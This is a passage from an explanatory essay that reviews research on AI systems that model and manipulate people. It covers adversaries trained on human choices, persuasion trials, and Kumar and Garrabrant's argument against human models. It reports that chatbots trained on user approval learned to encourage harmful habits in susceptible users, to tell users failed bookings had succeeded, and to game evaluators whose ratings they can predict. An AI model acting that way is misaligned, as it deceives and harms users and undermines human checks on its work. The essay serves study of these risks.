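- In a test of self-control with 350 trials, participants press a key for a common signal and hold back for a rare one. The adversary chose when the rare signals came, and it received no information about the participant. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the signals came at random. The adversary had put more of the rare signals towards the end, when people in the earlier data made more mistakes.
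- In a ten-round investment game, the participant starts each round with 20 units and sends some to a partner. The researchers triple the amount, and the partner decides how much to return. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible repaid generously at first, then less, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner who repaid at random. Another adversary, trained to equalise the two players' earnings, reduced the gap between them.

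In the first and third games, the adversary also fed each new participant's choices into the surrogate to track that person. The surrogate had at most ten internal units and could predict choices only in its own game. It modelled behaviour in a task and contained no beliefs, motives or emotions.

### Learning from approval

A chatbot can learn to exploit people without anyone asking it to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, to get more thumbs-up and fewer thumbs-down from users played by other language models. In a therapy-like setting, some simulated users wanted to continue a harmful habit and approved of replies that encouraged it. The chatbot learned to give such replies within a few rounds of training, although its developer had already trained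 it to behave safely.

They then made only 2% of the simulated users susceptible in this way. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. A made-up example shows why rewarding approval can lead to this. Suppose 100 users each give +1 for a reply they like and −1 for one they don't, and that 98 like only sound advice while two like only harmful encouragement. Sound advice for everyone scores 98 − 2 = 96, harmful encouragement for everyone scores −96, and encouraging just the two susceptible users scores 100. To get that top score, the chatbot only needs some clue about which users will approve. In the main experiment, the users' descriptions implied that the susceptible ones were gullible, but the result held even without that hint.

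Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Mixing in safety examples did little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings. In a travel-booking setting, the chatbot trained without the filter told users that failed bookings had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying but tried to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they wanted to go to New York in that weather. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change, including for the chatbot that targeted the 2%.

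The chatbot already knew a great deal about people from its training text, so it didn't learn to manipulate from approval alone. The training method can only reinforce replies that the chatbot already gives occasionally, so it must have been able to give manipulative ones beforehand. The simulated users were also language models, and Williams and colleagues did no experiments with real people. Their results show that approval can turn general knowledge of people into targeted manipulation, but not how well a system without that knowledge could manipulate.

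### Does it help to know the individual?

Persuasion trials come closer to measuring what a model of one person adds, because researchers can give a chatbot personal details in some conversations and withhold them in others. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a chatbot that tried to change their view, and rated it again. The table shows how much various changes to the chatbot added to its effect.

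| Change to the chatbot | Extra shift in opinion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Information about the participant | 0.43 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing among 12 or more draft replies by predicted persuasiveness, open models | 2.32 |
| The same, commercial models | 0.63 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | 2.94 |

The personal information included the participant's initial opinion and reasons and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party. Its effect was at most one point in every version. A model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations predicted persuasiveness, so the predictions drew on feedback from other people. On open models, that feedback had about five times the effect of information about the participant, but on commercial models the two effects were close.

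The benefit may be small partly because the untailored chatbot also learned about the participant. Conversations lasted seven turns on average, and people explain their views when they argue. The 0.43 points therefore measure the gain from knowing about the participant in advance, beyond what the chatbot could learn by talking.

Much of the chatbots' persuasive power seems to come from how much they can say about the topic. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots shifted opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the chatbots wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited a chatbot to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. In the 2025 trials, the methods that made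 chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate, so some of the claims that persuaded people were false.

In other trials, tailoring mattered more. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) reports four studies in which messages that ChatGPT matched to readers' psychological profiles did better than unmatched ones. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) compared tailored and generic appeals for donations. The tailored appeals raised more in its second study but not in its first. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones, so an attacker with a poor model of the reader would do better with a generic message. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most studies use the same message for everyone, which leaves the value of tailoring uncertain.

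Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, gave a chatbot information that people hadn't chosen to share. Each of their 24 participants argued with GPT-4 Turbo four times while wearing a virtual-reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. The chatbot received the measurements in two of the conversations. Before participants knew about this, they rated its persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the measurements and 2.33 without. Over all four conversations, participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without.

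This is a much larger effect than Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 for personal details, but the experiment doesn't show that the measurements caused it. When Wei and colleagues withheld the measurements, they also removed the instruction to infer the person's state and adapt to it. The chatbot that had the measurements also asked fewer questions, with question marks in 68% of its replies, compared with 92% for the chatbot without them. A more assertive style might persuade people by itself, and a chatbot can adopt one without any sensor data. Giving the chatbot another participant's measurements, with the same instruction, would have separated the two explanations.

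### AI without models of people

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant propose more work on artificial general intelligence that doesn't model people at all. Such AI would match or exceed people across most tasks. They use "human model" to mean anything a system learns about how people think, behave or judge, including a prediction of what they will approve of.

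Their first argument concerns checking a system's work. If a system that knows nothing about people designs a transport network and the design looks good to a human committee, that is fairly strong evidence that it is good. The evidence is weaker if the system can predict what the committee likes. Suppose there are 100 possible designs, of which ten are good and look good, one is bad but looks even better, and the rest look bad. A system with no human model submits designs at random, so on average one in eleven of the designs the committee approves is bad. A system that picks the design with the highest predicted rating submits the bad one every time.

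Their second argument is that manipulation is much easier for a system with a good psychological model of people. They write that "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small error in building the system could turn modelling into manipulation. They also worry that a detailed enough model of a person might be able to suffer.

The experiments above show that an attacker doesn't need a psychological model if it has a substitute. Shared sensitivity to photographs was enough to shift people's perception slightly, and recorded choices were enough for Dezfouli and colleagues' adversaries. Training on approval can also give a system a model that its designers left out. If developers trained the transport system on the committee's ratings for long enough, it would learn what the committee likes. Kumar and Garrabrant recognise a mild form of this problem.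 When developers reject designs that look wrong and modify the system, they gradually select for systems whose faults they can't see. They consider this pressure weaker than the pressure in a system that models its judges, because selection by developers acts less often.

But none of these experiments removed both feedback and human data, so they don't count against the broader proposal. The image classifiers learned from photographs that people had taken and labelled, the adversaries from human choices, and the chatbots from human text. The closest comparison to a case with neither resource is the simulated robots, which almost never lost to untrained opponents. An AI system trained in an artificial world and judged by an automatic checker might be about as badly placed to manipulate people as those opponents were to beat the robots.

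The persuasion trials don't test the claim about manipulation either. They compare a chatbot that knows more about a person with one that knows less, but both have learned from human text what people in general find convincing. Dezfouli and colleagues' comparison with Q-learning is more relevant. It supports Kumar and Garrabrant, since the adversary with data on people did much better.

Removing human data and approval would lower the risk of manipulation without eliminating it, and might also rule out many of the uses that make advanced AI worth building. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it is hard to specify a useful task without reference to what people want. A transport network, for example, has to suit its passengers, and even abstract puzzles carry some information about the people who designed them. Someone also has to look at the results eventually, and each correction gives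 the developers' next version a little feedback.

### Why people are harder to query

An attacker can send a network thousands of nearly identical pictures without changing the network. People notice repetition and can take longer to decide. In Elsayed and colleagues' experiment, more viewing time generally undid the illusion. After Wei and colleagues told participants about the sensing, the chatbot's advantage in rated persuasiveness fell from 1.42 points to 0.33. Tiredness or practice may explain part of this drop, because the conversations after the announcement always came last.

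People also remember, so each attempt changes the target. In one of Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the shift in opinion remained a month later. An attacker who fails to persuade someone can't reset them before trying a different argument. Someone who has spotted a trick can also warn others, whereas KataGo kept losing to ring attacks until its developer retrained it.

An attacker can collect few answers from one person compared with the number needed to measure weak effects. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether one altered picture shifts someone's choices from 50% to 52%. The random error in a measured percentage is about 50 points divided by the square root of the number of answers, so reducing it to one point takes about 2,500 answers. At five seconds each, that is about three and a half hours for a single picture, and the person would remember their earlier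 answers. In comparison, Square Attack typically fooled an undefended image classifier within a few dozen queries.

Attackers can partly get around the limit on querying any one person by spreading their queries over many people or moving them to a surrogate model. Dezfouli and colleagues used a surrogate because they considered it impractical to train an adversary directly on people, who respond slowly, and because the training needs too many examples. Some of their adversaries trained against the surrogate for up to 900,000 steps. A company with a popular chatbot can collect a few reactions from each of very many users, much as Hackenburg and colleagues pooled 56,283 conversations. Pooling works to the extent that people react alike or, as in Williams and colleagues' simulation, that the attacker can recognise the susceptible ones. The attack still has to work on each new person within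 the first few attempts.
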